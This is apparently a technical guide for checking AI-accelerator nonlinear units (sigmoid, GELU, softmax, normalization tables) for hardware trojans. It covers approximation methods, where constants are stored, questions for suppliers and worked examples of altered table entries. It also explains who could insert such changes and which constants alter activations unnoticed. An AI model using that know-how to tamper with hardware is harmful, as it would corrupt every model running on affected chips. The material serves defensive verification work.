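# Trojans in hardware units for sigmoid, GELU, softmax and normalization

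## What is being checked: nonlinear functions and hardware trojans

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that runs neural networks faster and on less energy than a general-purpose processor. Multipliers and adders do most of its arithmetic. A much smaller circuit, the nonlinear unit, computes the functions that a network uses between multiplications, such as sigmoid, GELU, softmax and layer normalization. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit made during its design, manufacture or build process. A trojan in the nonlinear unit alters a function that every model on the chip may depend on, without changing the models' files.

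### The functions and where they sit

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by trained weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a nonlinear function. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, write this as

$$H_l = f_l(W_l \cdot H_{l-1})$$

where $H_{l-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, and $f_l$ is its activation function. The results are the layer's activations. Without $f$ there would be no point in stacking layers: two layers of plain weighted sums, $W_2(W_1x)$, give the same result as one layer with the weights $W_2W_1$.

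For example, inputs of 2 and −1 with weights of 0.5 and 3 give a weighted sum of −2. ReLU turns that into 0, sigmoid into about 0.119 and GELU into about −0.046.

In the formulas below, $x$ is a single number and $x_i$ is one of $n$ numbers in a vector. The letters $m$ and $v$ stand for a mean and a variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for trained constants, and $\varepsilon$ for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

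| Function | Formula | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ | It squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, for yes/no probabilities and for gates that let a signal through in part. |
| Tanh | $(e^{x}-e^{-x})/(e^{x}+e^{-x})$ | It does the same for the range −1 to 1, so that outputs centre on zero. |
| ReLU | $\max(0, x)$ | It removes negative values at almost no cost in hardware. |
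| ReLU6 | $\min(\max(0, x), 6)$ | It also caps the output at 6, which suits chips that store activations in few bits. |
| GELU | $x \cdot \Phi(x)$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution | It is a smooth version of ReLU, common in transformers. |
| Softmax | $e^{x_i} / \sum_j e^{x_j}$ | It turns a vector of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. |
| Batch normalization | $\gamma (x-m)/\sqrt{v+\varepsilon} + \beta$, with $m$ and $v$ stored from training | It keeps each channel of an image network in a steady range. |
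| Layer normalization | $\gamma_i (x_i-m)/\sqrt{v+\varepsilon} + \beta_i$, with $m$ and $v$ taken from the vector itself | It brings each vector to a standard mean and spread before the next layer. |
| RMS normalization | $\gamma_i x_i / \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2 + \varepsilon}$ | It controls only the size of the vector, which saves computing the mean. |

The most useful distinction for a checker is between scalar functions and row-wise functions. A scalar function, such as sigmoid, tanh, ReLU, ReLU6 or GELU, takes one number and returns one number. In a row-wise function, every output depends on the whole input vector. For example, softmax of the scores 2, 1 and 0 gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Raising only the last score from 0 to 2 lowers the first output to 0.422, although the first score is unchanged. Layer normalization and RMS normalization are also row-wise. In row-wise functions,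 an error in a shared quantity, such as the sum or the variance, affects every output in the row.

After training, batch normalization is no longer a row-wise function. Its mean and variance are fixed constants, so the formula reduces to one multiplication and one addition per number. Designers usually merge these into the weights of the preceding layer, and the nonlinear unit then contains no batch-normalization circuit.

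A typical image classifier is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Each stage slides small filters over the image, then applies batch normalization, followed by ReLU or ReLU6. There may be dozens of these stages. A final layer produces one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax does not change which class wins, because it keeps the order of the scores.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, lean on these functions more heavily. A transformer block has two halves, attention and a feed-forward network, with a layer normalization or RMS normalization for each. Attention compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with the others and mixes their contents accordingly:

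$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, which are three projections of the input, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. In every block, softmax sets how much each token contributes, so it matters far more here than when it only labels the output of a classifier. The feed-forward half then widens the vector, applies an activation function and narrows it again. *Transformer Algorithmics* (2026), a hardware tutorial that has not been peer reviewed, describes a move in recent language models from ReLU and GELU to a gated form called SwiGLU. SwiGLU uses the activation function SiLU, $x \cdot \sigma(x)$. The tutorial's hardware version builds SiLU from a sigmoid circuit and a multiplier, so a change to the sigmoid also changes SiLU.

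A chip can store these numbers in fixed-point or floating-point format. A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed scale. With 8 bits, including one for the sign, and a step of 1/16, the chip can represent −8 to 7.9375, and it stores 1.5 as the integer 24. A floating-point number has an exponent that sets its scale, so the step between neighboring values grows with the size of the number. In the common 16-bit format, the step is about 0.001 just above 1 and 0.5 just below 1,000.

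A scalar function with an 8-bit input has 256 possible inputs, and one with a 16-bit input has 65,536, whatever model the chip is running. A checker can therefore test all of them. Testing every input is infeasible for a softmax over 1,000 16-bit scores, which has $2^{16{,}000}$ possible inputs.

### Trojans, and who could insert one

Descriptions of hardware trojans usually distinguish the trigger, which is the condition that switches the trojan on, from the payload, which is what the trojan does once it is on. A payload in a nonlinear unit might flatten a sigmoid over some range or return a wrong scale for a whole row. Some trojans have no trigger. These always-on changes are altered constants or circuits that act on every input in the affected range from the first day.

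Always-on trojans are rare in the research literature. According to *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on accelerators and defences against them, this is because checks of the design and tests of the finished chip are likely to reveal the effect. That holds only if testers compare the unit's outputs with the correct ones. A nonlinear unit's correct outputs are themselves approximations, because the circuit works from stored values or short line segments, so a small deviation from the textbook formula is little evidence of a trojan. Testers need a reference model, a trusted description of the exact output the unit should give for each input, including approximation errors.

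Many people and tools handle the circuit before it reaches a buyer. A supplier of circuit designs may have sold the nonlinear unit as a finished block. The chip integrator, which combines bought blocks with its own, can alter any of them, and so can a single employee there. A compiler or build tool can also change a design while translating it into hardware. *FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrated this on a small programmable board, using a tool that generates accelerators automatically. Accuracy fell even though the original model and its trained weights were unchanged.

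A trojan can also be inserted at the foundry, the factory that makes the chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, argue that this needn't involve the whole company, since one person with access to the design files could make the substitution. Someone who intercepts the files on their way to the foundry could do the same. Once the chip is made, the trojan can't be removed with a patch.

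*Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey from the attacker's side, adds attackers at the testing and distribution stages and a separate category for programmable chips, making seven attack scenarios in all. Some nonlinear units keep their function tables in writable memory, which a driver or firmware fills at start-up. None of the seven scenarios covers an attacker who controls that software and can therefore change the function of a correctly manufactured chip. Strictly speaking, this isn't a hardware trojan, because the circuit is still the one its designer intended. But the activations are still wrong, and a comparison with the reference model would catch them in the same way. The problem is much easier to fix, by reloading the correct table and finding out who had write access.

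### Why the nonlinear unit deserves its own check

The unit and its contents are small. A complete function table for an 8-bit input with 16-bit outputs takes up 512 bytes, while a language model has billions of weights. An attacker can alter a few constants in the table without knowing those weights. Clements and Lao, by contrast, designed an attack that started from the trained network and searched for particular neurons to disturb.

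Those few constants are also used to compute many activations. A transformer with 32 blocks and a feed-forward width of 11,008 evaluates its activation function 352,256 times for every token. An accelerator often contains several copies of the nonlinear unit, each serving a group of processing elements (the small, identical circuits that do the multiplying). A change in the shared design appears in every copy, while a change in only one physical copy affects just the activations that pass through it.

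Neural networks generally tolerate small random errors, as Lee and colleagues point out, and hardware designers exploit this tolerance when they build approximate circuits. That is some reason to worry less, but a wrong table entry returns the same wrong value every time an input lands on it. Such errors may push in one direction and accumulate from layer to layer, where random errors would partly cancel. They may also have no effect, if the model hardly ever uses the affected range. Telling these cases apart requires the model's actual activations.

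The small size also helps the defender. A person can quickly read out 512 bytes and compare them with the intended values, but no comparable check exists for the rest of the chip.

### Has anyone found one?

No trojan appears to have been publicly confirmed in an AI accelerator in use. Five searches of news, the web and preprints on 4 December 2026 found none, but five searches are not many and don't show that none exists.

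Reports of trojans found in practice are nearly as rare for chips in general. Schneier on Security's *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (2018) quotes a research abstract's statement that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Tech Design Forum's undated *Hardware trojan attacks and countermeasures* likewise reports that there is no known publicly disclosed case of a trojan deployed without the designer's knowledge. A hardware-security manager at the chip firm Rambus said the same in Semiconductor Engineering's *The growing number of threats are cause for concern*.

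The hardware trojan cases that made headlines are unsupported or at least disputed. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that a tiny spy chip had been found on server boards from the manufacturer Supermicro. New Electronics' *Trust no-one* reports that government security agencies on both sides of the Atlantic said they could find no evidence of it. In another case, researchers found an undocumented way into a programmable chip that the press linked to China and the military. A critic quoted by SecurityWeek accepted the finding but saw no evidence that anyone had planted it maliciously.

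Thubron's *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over alleged tracking functions and backdoors in its H20 AI chip. Nvidia's security chief denied all of it in a post that TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips* dates to 5 August. Both parties have an interest in the outcome, so their statements don't establish whether the chip contains such functions. The accusation also did not concern the chip's arithmetic.

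In the other story, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated that it could change a model's answers by remotely tampering with its weights in the memory of an Nvidia platform. In one test, the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack required access to the network and certain protections to be switched off. It did not alter the chip's circuits, so it is more relevant to writable values, including function tables, than to trojans in silicon.

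The empty record should reassure a buyer somewhat, but less than it first seems to, because trojans are hard to find even for people who are looking. Dorschel and colleagues identified pairs of logic cells that had different functions but were indistinguishable in the electron-microscope images they studied. That kind of inspection also usually destroys the chip. The German research institute IHP, which studied manipulated hardware for the country's federal security office, similarly concluded in *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024) that every production step offers an opening for manipulation, and that finding it afterwards is extremely difficult. The record therefore gives no usable estimate of how common trojans are. A decision about a particular unit has to rest on who had access to it and on the results of checking its outputs.

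The checker first identifies the type of circuit, because a stored table and a polynomial fail in different ways. The checker then works out how a change would affect the outputs and, drawing on some existing experiments, judges how dangerous that effect would be for the models in question. These answers determine which inputs an acceptance test must cover and how small a deviation it must detect. Finally, the checker monitors the accelerator while it runs, to catch a trigger that no test input activated or a table that somebody overwrites after the test.

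## Finding out how a unit computes its function

Two fault-free nonlinear units can give different outputs for the same input because their designers chose different methods of computing the function. One designer stores the function's values, another approximates the curve with short line segments or parabolas, and another uses the way computers represent floating-point numbers. The method determines which constants the unit contains and which small errors it makes even without a fault.

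### Function tables

In the simplest method, the designer calculates the answer for every possible input in advance and stores the answers in a function table. The unit uses the input as an address and reads out the value stored there. *PALUTE* (2026), which describes an accelerator that performs lookups inside its memory, gives an example with 4-bit inputs from −8 to 7, so the table has 16 entries.

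The only error comes from rounding the stored values. If the outputs have a step of 1/256, the entry for sigmoid at −2 is 31/256, or 0.1211, while the true value is 0.1192. No correct entry is off by more than half a step.

The number of entries doubles with every extra input bit, so designers rarely use a full table for 16-bit inputs, which would take up 128 KiB with 16-bit outputs. A sigmoid table needs only half its entries, because $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$, and the same table can also serve tanh, because $\tanh(x) = 2\sigma(2x) - 1$. A designer can also store fewer entries where the curve barely bends. Texas Instruments (2021) documents such a table for 1/x, although it isn't part of a neural-network unit. A full table for its 12-bit inputs would have 4,096 entries, but this one has 1,216, with one for each of the first 256 inputs and one for every fourth input after that.

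Manuals often call a function table a lookup table, or LUT. On programmable chips, LUT also means a logic cell, so the "LUTs" counted in a supplier's report may be logic cells rather than function tables.

### Straight-line segments

A unit that stores lines needs a much smaller table than one that stores output values. The designer divides the input range into segments and gives each one a slope $k_i$ and an intercept $b_i$. The unit finds the segment that contains the input, reads its two constants and computes $k_i x + b_i$. *Genetic Quantization-Aware Approximation for Non-Linear Operations in Transformers* (2024) calls this a widely accepted strategy for saving hardware.

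PLAN, a sigmoid design from 1997, is small enough to write out in full:

$$\text{PLAN}(x) = \begin{cases} 0.25x + 0.5 & 0 \le x < 1 \\ 0.125x + 0.625 & 1 \le x < 2.375 \\ 0.03125x + 0.84375 & 2.375 \le x < 5 \\ 1 & x \ge 5 \end{cases}$$

For a negative input, the unit computes the result for the input's absolute value and subtracts it from 1. At −2, it computes 0.125 × 2 + 0.625 = 0.875 and returns 0.125, while the true sigmoid is 0.1192.

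PLAN needs three slopes, three intercepts, three breakpoints (the inputs where one segment ends and the next begins) and the final value of 1. The slopes are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, so the circuit can shift the input right by two, three or five bits instead of using a multiplier.

PLAN's largest error is 0.0189, at x = 1. Near x = 3.4, its output is 0.0177 too low. At the breakpoint x = 2.375, the output drops from 0.9219 to 0.9180 as the input rises, although a true sigmoid never falls. A checker who tests only whether the output keeps rising would therefore report a fault in a correct PLAN unit.

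Many units use segments of equal width so that the upper bits of the input can serve directly as the segment number. AMD's *Lookup Table Configuration* (2026), the documentation of a software library, gives an example with four upper and four lower bits. The upper bits select one of 16 pairs of slope and offset, and the lower bits give the position within the segment. These 32 constants replace the 256 entries of a full table.

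With straight-line segments, the worst error shrinks with the square of the segment width. Sixteen equal segments between −8 and 8 can hold a sigmoid's error to about 0.006, and 32 can hold it to about 0.0015. Designers can reduce the error without adding segments by making them short where the curve bends and long where it is nearly straight. *Flex-SFU* (2023) and *NLI* (2026) both do this. The breakpoints are then constants that the checker must also compare, because altering one changes which line some inputs get, even though every slope and intercept stays correct.

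### Quadratic interpolation

A parabola follows a curve more closely than a line does. In quadratic interpolation, the upper bits of the input select a segment, the unit reads three constants, and the remaining bits give the distance $t$ from the start of the segment. The unit then computes

$$C_0 + C_1 t + C_2 t^2$$

For a sigmoid between 2 and 3, one suitable set of constants is 0.8808, 0.1016 and −0.0298. At an input of 2.3, $t$ is 0.3 and the result is 0.9086. The true value is 0.9089, while a straight line drawn between the curve's values at 2 and 3 gives 0.9023. With the 16 equal segments of the earlier example, parabolas can hold the error to about 0.0007, but they need 48 constants instead of 32. Halving the segment width divides the error by eight.

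Table interpolation is the classic method for GPUs. In *Fermi and Kepler GPU Special Function Units*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a contributor wrote that the special function unit uses quadratic interpolation in read-only tables with fixed-point arithmetic. The contributor cited *A High-Performance Area-Efficient Multifunction Interpolator* by Oberman and Siu (2005) for the design. Fermi and Kepler are GPU generations from the early 2010s, and a forum post is weak evidence even for those, so a checker shouldn't assume that a current GPU works the same way.

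*High-Speed Function Approximation Using a Minimax Quadratic Interpolator*, by Piñeiro, Oberman and colleagues, describes a closely related design for computing reciprocals, square roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions, among others. In such a unit, each function has its own table of constants, but all the functions share the circuit that squares $t$ and adds up the terms. Checking a function's table is therefore not enough to show that its results are correct, because the fault may be in the shared circuit.

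According to the forum thread, an ordinary call to the cosine function doesn't use the special function unit. It runs a more precise calculation on the general arithmetic circuits, unless the programmer asks for the fast version or sets a compiler option that selects it. A test program compiled with the wrong option could therefore pass on every input without ever exercising the unit. Besides graphics, GPUs with such units run safety-critical software in cars and factories, as Rodriguez Condia, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues point out.

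### The exponential

Segments work badly on the exponential function over its full range. $e^x$ is about 0.00005 at −10 and about 22,000 at 10, so no fixed output step suits both ends. Designers use range reduction instead: they rewrite the input so that the circuit has to approximate only a short interval. The usual starting point is

$$e^x = 2^{x/\ln 2} = 2^n \cdot 2^f$$

where $n$ is the whole part of $x/\ln 2$, rounded down, and $f$ is the fraction left over, between 0 and 1. Multiplying by $2^n$ costs almost nothing in binary. Only $2^f$ needs an approximation.

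Schraudolph (1999), in *A Fast, Compact Approximation of the Exponential Function*, found a way to do this with one multiplication and one addition. A floating-point number has an exponent field and a fraction field, the mantissa $m$, and its value is $(1+m)$ times a power of two. If a program writes a whole number into the exponent field and then reads the memory as a floating-point number, it gets two to that power. If the number has a fractional part, the fraction spills over into the mantissa, and the result is $2^n(1+f)$. In effect, the method draws a straight line from each power of two to the next. In the 64-bit format, the program writes the integer

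$$i = \frac{2^{20}}{\ln 2}\,x + 1023 \cdot 2^{20} - c$$

into the upper half of the number.

The best value of the adjustment $c$ depends on which error the designer wants to minimize. Schraudolph calculated that 45,799 gives the smallest worst-case error, 2.98%. With 60,801 the root-mean-square error is lowest, but the worst case rises to 3.94%. With 68,243 the average error is lowest, at 1.48%, and the worst case is 4.41%. All three are legitimate choices, and their outputs can differ by more than a percent. A reference model with the wrong $c$ would therefore flag nearly every output of a Trojan-free unit.

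#### I-BERT's polynomial

Kim, Gholami and colleagues wanted a transformer that runs on integers alone, without any floating-point circuits. For the exponential in softmax, Kim, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *I-BERT*, rely on the fact that softmax first subtracts the largest score, so that no input is above zero. They split the input into $x = -z\ln 2 + p$, where $z$ is a whole number and $p$ lies between −0.693 and 0, and use a parabola for the remainder:

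$$e^p \approx 0.3585(p + 1.353)^2 + 0.344$$

For x = −2, the calculation has four steps:

1. Divide 2 by ln 2, which is 0.6931. The result is 2.885, and its whole part gives z = 2.
2. Compute the remainder: p = −2 + 2 × 0.6931 = −0.6137.
3. Put p into the parabola: 0.3585 × (0.7393)² + 0.344 = 0.5399.
4. Shift the result two places to the right, which divides it by 4 and gives 0.1350.

The true value is 0.1353. Kim and colleagues report a maximum error of 0.0019, which is less than 1/256, the step between neighboring values when 8 bits cover the range 0 to 1. The printed constants give a slightly larger maximum error, about 0.0021 near p = −0.14, probably because the paper rounds them.

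An integer circuit also doesn't use the printed decimals directly. It uses whole numbers that depend on the input step, so ln 2, 1.353 and 0.344 become different integers when the step changes. With a coarse step of 1/16, for instance, they become 11, 21 and 245, and the same four-step calculation gives 0.1274 instead of 0.1350. I-BERT avoids most of this loss of precision by using 32-bit integers for the nonlinear functions. A checker's reference model has to include the input step and every rounding rule as well as the formula and its decimals.

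#### SoftEx and VEXP

Recent designs still build on these ideas. Belano, Tortorella and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI with High-Accuracy Accelerated Softmax*, present SoftEx, an accelerator for softmax and GELU. It works in bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format with a 7-bit mantissa. SoftEx starts with Schraudolph's method and then corrects the mantissa, replacing the line $1+f$ with $1+P(f)$:

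$$P(f) = \begin{cases} \alpha f(f + \gamma_1) & 0 \le f < 0.5 \\ \text{not}\big(\beta\,\text{not}(f)\,(f + \gamma_2)\big) & 0.5 \le f < 1 \end{cases}$$

Here "not" flips every bit of a number, which gives almost exactly one minus that number and avoids a subtraction. The constants are α = 0.21875, β = 0.4375, γ₁ = 3.296875 and γ₂ = 2.171875. A random search with a million trials found them, so a checker can't derive them from the definition of the exponential and has to get them from the designers.

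The designers' paper describes α and β as 4-bit integers in units of 1/16. β is 7/16, which fits this format, but α is 7/32, which is not a whole number of sixteenths. The circuit presumably uses a finer unit for α, and the source code published by Belano and colleagues should show which one.

On 100 million random inputs, SoftEx's exponential had an average error of 0.14% and a worst error of 0.78%. The worst error is about the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values just above a power of two, so a better polynomial would improve accuracy little in this format.

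*VEXP* (Wang, Islamoglu and colleagues, 2025) adds the same algorithm, with the same four constants, to a processor as a new instruction, and software does the rest of softmax. The exponential circuit takes two clock cycles, compared with 319 for the software routine it replaces, and adds 1% to the area of an eight-core cluster. In a software simulation of the new exponential, the language model GPT-2 predicted text as well as with ordinary bfloat16 arithmetic, and an image classifier kept its accuracy of 80.3%.

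Each of the eight cores contains four copies of the circuit. One version of the instruction uses a single copy and another uses all four at once. A test that runs only the single-copy version would leave three quarters of the copies unchecked.

The methods give these results for $e^{-2}$, whose true value is 0.1353, before the unit rounds the answer to its output format:

| Design | Constants | Result for $e^{-2}$ | Error at −2 | Worst error |
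|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schraudolph, c = 0 | scale, offset | 0.1393 | +2.9% | about 6.1% |
| Schraudolph, c = 60,801 | scale, offset | 0.1321 | −2.4% | 3.9% |
| I-BERT | ln 2 and three for the parabola | 0.1350 | −0.3% | 0.0019 (absolute) |
| SoftEx and VEXP | 1/ln 2 and four for the correction | 0.1357 | +0.3% | 0.78% |

### GELU

The cumulative normal distribution in GELU has no simple formula. Nearly every design replaces it with a function that the hardware can already compute. One common shortcut is $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$. A closer one is

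$$\text{GELU}(x) \approx \tfrac{x}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big(\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x + 0.044715x^3)\big)\Big)$$

Belano and colleagues print the coefficient of $x^3$ as 11/123, which is twice the usual value. This looks like a misprint, but a reference model that used it would be wrong by about 0.02 at x = 2, which is more than the error of some GELU circuits.

I-BERT approximates the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. GELU is exactly $\tfrac{x}{2}(1 + \text{erf}(x/\sqrt{2}))$, and Kim and colleagues replace erf with

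$$L(u) = \text{sgn}(u)\big[-0.2888\,(\min(|u|, 1.769) - 1.769)^2 + 1\big]$$

where sgn(u) is the sign of u. For x = −2, u is −1.414 and L(u) is −0.9636, which gives a GELU of −0.036. The correct value is −0.046. The largest error between −4 and 4 is 0.018. Beyond about 2.5 in either direction the approximation becomes flat, so the unit returns exactly 0 for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. It also has a slight kink at zero, because L jumps there from −0.096 to 0.096. Multiplying by x hides the jump but leaves the change of slope. Both features are normal for this design and would look suspicious in almost any other.

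An approximation may have little effect on a model's results. Across four language tasks, Kim and colleagues measured an average score of 92.3 with exact GELU and 92.7 with their approximation, an improvement they could not explain. A cruder approximation with a maximum error of 0.068 scored 92.0. But Belano and colleagues found that using the sigmoid shortcut with Schraudolph's exponential changed the labels a vision transformer gave to 4.96% of its test images. With the tanh formula instead of the sigmoid shortcut, only 0.65% of the labels changed. Changed labels are weak evidence of tampering until the checker knows how many the untampered approximation changes.

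Other designs build GELU from exponentials. SoftEx uses a sum of four terms of the form $a_i e^{-b_i x^2}$, with eight constants in all, and leaves the simpler steps to the processor cores. This method changed 0.27% of the labels. *Reusing Softmax Hardware Unit for GELU Computation in Transformers* (2024) describes a unit that computes GELU with a softmax over two elements. The unit approximates the fractional power of two with eight straight-line segments. In both designs, a change to the exponential would affect both softmax and GELU.

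#### Learned segments

With NN-LUT, a method from 2022, a designer trains a tiny neural network with one layer of ReLU functions to imitate GELU or another target, instead of choosing the segments by hand. The network's output is a chain of straight lines, with a bend wherever a ReLU switches on or off. A short calculation turns the trained weights into slopes, intercepts and breakpoints. The accelerator needs only those, and does one table lookup, one multiplication and one addition for each input.

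Two training runs can end with different tables that are equally good, so the checker can't recompute the right one and needs the final constants from whoever ran the training. Belano and colleagues say that NN-LUT's developers also propose tuning the table to a particular model for better accuracy, which ties the hardware to that model. *NLI* reports that the accuracy of large language models drops sharply with NN-LUT's tables, and attributes the drop to functions with a wide input range.

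### Where the constants are stored

A constant in fixed logic has no memory cell. PLAN divides by four with wires that connect each input bit to a position two places lower, and SoftEx's exponential also stores no precomputed values. Such constants can change only before the chip leaves the factory. The checker can look for them in the design files or infer them from the outputs, but can't read them out of the finished unit.

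Read-only memory (ROM) gives the same protection on a manufactured chip, since its contents are part of the layout. It is easier to inspect, because its values are stored in a regular block and a checker with the design files can compare them entry by entry. The protection is much weaker on a programmable chip, because a configuration file supplies both the logic and the ROM contents, and anyone who can replace that file can change them. A fixed table may also be used with adjustable parts. Texas Instruments' table for 1/x is in ROM, but software sets the final shift through a register.

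Many accelerators use writable tables instead, so that the same circuit can compute activation functions invented after the chip was made. Semiconductor Engineering's *Implementing AI Activation Functions* quotes an industry source who calls the growing number of these functions a challenge, particularly for low-power chips.

#### NVDLA's two tables

The best-documented example is NVDLA, NVIDIA's open accelerator design. According to NVDLA's *LUT programming*, the unit for activation functions has two lookup tables, X with 65 entries and Y with 257. Each entry has 16 bits, so the tables take up 644 bytes in total. The hardware interpolates linearly between neighboring entries.

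One table covers the whole input range coarsely, and the other covers a small, steep part of it more finely. For sigmoid and tanh, the guide recommends Y for the whole range and X for the steep part. If Y covers −8 to 8, its entries are 1/16 apart. X could then cover −1 to 1 with entries 1/32 apart. X also has an exponential mode, in which its entries are at successive powers of two. The guide recommends this mode for an older type of normalization whose inputs can range from 0 to 100 million.

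The output depends on the entries and on other settings that software controls. These include the range of each table, the slopes for inputs beyond the ends, and a priority bit that selects X or Y where the two overlap. Two more bits select a table when an input is too high or too low for both. A checker who compares all 322 entries but ignores these settings could miss a change that affects a large part of the range.

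The driver loads a table by writing one setting and then the values in order, while the hardware advances the address automatically. According to the guide, programmers should start with the first entry, replace the entire table and wait until the unit is idle. A network that uses both sigmoid and tanh may need different table values for different layers. Rewriting a table is therefore normal, so the checker needs a list of the permitted tables and the layers they belong to.

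The host processor reaches these registers over a configuration bus, according to NVDLA's *Integrator's Manual*. RidgeRun's *NVIDIA Jetson Xavier* explains that the main system processor manages the individual units in the Jetson Xavier, an embedded computer module with NVDLA cores. Anyone who controls the driver or the operating system's kernel on that module can probably change the function.

NVDLA also lets software read the entries back, so a loaded table can be quickly compared with the approved one. A ROM or fixed circuit in a finished chip allows this only if the designer has provided a way to read it. Reading the entries doesn't show what the unit does with them, so it can't replace comparing outputs. After each layer, the hardware reports how many inputs fell only in X, only in Y, in both, or beyond the ends. These counts show which parts of the tables a model uses.

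A chip whose data sheet names NVDLA may not have the activation table, which is a build option that the chip maker can leave out.

#### Tables in ordinary memory

Some systems keep the table in the program's own memory. Synopsys' *Look-Up Tables (LUT) Manipulation Prototypes and Function List* describes a machine-learning library for embedded processors in which the programmer reserves memory, creates the table there and passes it to the function that needs it. Anyone who can write to that memory, through a fault or an attack, can alter the activation function. Some compilers put the table among the compiled model's constants. A checksum of the model file then also covers the table, if the checker computes it after compilation.

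One unit can combine several of these locations. The exponential in SoftEx is fixed logic, but the accelerator loads the eight weights for GELU from memory into buffers. Someone with access to the memory of such a chip could change GELU while leaving softmax intact.

### What to ask the supplier

The checker can work out much of this from the unit's inputs and outputs, and so test the supplier's answers. For a scalar function with 8-bit or 16-bit inputs, the checker can record every output and subtract each one from the next. Equal differences over a stretch of inputs point to a straight line, with breakpoints where the difference changes. Differences that grow or shrink steadily point to a parabola. Runs of identical outputs where the true curve is steep suggest a table with fewer entries than inputs. For an exponential, a relative error that repeats every 0.693 in the input shows that the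 unit uses range reduction by ln 2. Coarse output rounding can blur all of these patterns.

Measurements of this kind describe the unit as somebody built it, including any malicious change. They can expose a false description, but they can't supply the reference model. For that, the supplier has to answer some specific questions:

1. Which functions does the unit compute directly, and which does it build from others, such as GELU from the exponential?
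2. What method does it use for each function, and what are all the constants and breakpoints as exact bit patterns rather than rounded decimals?
3. How does it round at each step, and what does it return for inputs beyond the range, infinities and invalid numbers?
4. Is there a program that reproduces every output bit for bit, and did someone other than the circuit's designer write or check it?
5. If a search or a training run produced the constants, who holds the final values, and do they depend on a particular model?
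6. Is each constant in fixed logic, ROM, a writable register or ordinary memory?
7. Which software can write to the tables and to the settings around them, can the owner lock them after start-up, and can the checker read them back?
8. How many physical copies of the unit does the chip contain, and how can a test reach each one?
9. Which instructions and compiler options use the unit, and which ones bypass it?
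10. Which version of the design do these answers describe, and what has changed between that version and the delivered chip?

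## Working out what a changed entry or segment would do

To predict the effect of an altered constant, the checker needs to know how far the output moves, which depends on the circuit, and how often the affected inputs occur, which depends on the model. The three worked examples below are original calculations, not published measurements. Any input frequencies in them are calculated from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Real inputs follow other distributions, sometimes very different ones.

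### One entry in a tanh table

Take a function table with 256 entries for tanh between −4 and 4. Each entry serves an interval of 8/256 = 0.03125. The share of inputs that read an entry is roughly the height of the bell curve at that point times the width of the interval:

- near 0: 0.399 × 0.03125 = 1.2%
- near 3: 0.0044 × 0.03125 = 0.014%

In a layer of 4,096 activations, the unit reads the first entry about 51 times per pass on average and the second, near 3, about 0.6 times. In more than half of passes, it doesn't read the second entry at all.

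*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) proves that flipping one bit in a lookup table changes the output for exactly one input pattern. The theorem applies to neurons that each have their own table with one-bit outputs, not to a shared table, and its average error is calculated on the assumption that all patterns are equally common. If they were equally common here, every entry would serve 0.39% of the activations.

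If the entry at 0 returns 1 instead of 0, the error is 1. Near 3 the correct value is 0.995, and the worst value within tanh's range is −1, an error of almost 2. A simple way to combine size and frequency is to multiply the squared error by the share of inputs that use the entry. The result is 0.0125 for the change at 0 and 0.00055 for the worst change near 3, which is less than a twentieth as large.

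Neighboring entries differ by about 0.031 near 0 but by only 0.0003 near 3. Raising an entry by 0.01 therefore makes it larger than the next entry near 3, but not near 0. A check that the output never falls would miss the change near 0, which is the more damaging of the two. A comparison with the reference model would find both.

In tables that use linear interpolation, such as NVDLA's, each entry is an end point of two straight lines, so one wrong entry changes both. The error is largest at that entry and falls linearly to zero at its neighbors. With entries 1/16 apart, a wrong entry at 0 would affect about 5% of standard normal inputs, and their average error would be half the maximum.

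### One intercept in a PLAN sigmoid

*Piecewise linear approximation applied to nonlinear function of a neural network* (Amin, Curtis and Hayes-Gill, 1997) presents PLAN, which uses the line 0.125x + 0.625 for inputs from 1 to 2.375. Suppose somebody lowers the intercept from 0.625 to 0.375.

The result for 2 falls from 0.875 to 0.625, and by symmetry the result for −2 rises from 0.125 to 0.375. The output is off by 0.25 for every input between 1 and 2.375 in absolute value. Under the standard normal assumption, about 30% of inputs fall in this range, or about 1,230 in a layer of 4,096 activations.

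As the input rises past 1, the output drops from 0.75 to 0.5. At 2.375 it jumps back up from 0.672 to 0.918. The negative side has two matching jumps.

For comparison, Bosso, Nardini and colleagues (2025), in *An Area-Efficient and Low-Error FPGA-Based Sigmoid Function Approximation*, report a mean absolute error of 0.00166 for their own 16-bit sigmoid, about 150 times smaller than 0.25. They built two versions, one for the lowest average error and one for the lowest worst-case error. Both versions use the same algorithm file and differ only in a separate file that holds the coefficients and region boundaries. A reviewer who checks only the algorithm file in such a design would miss an altered intercept.

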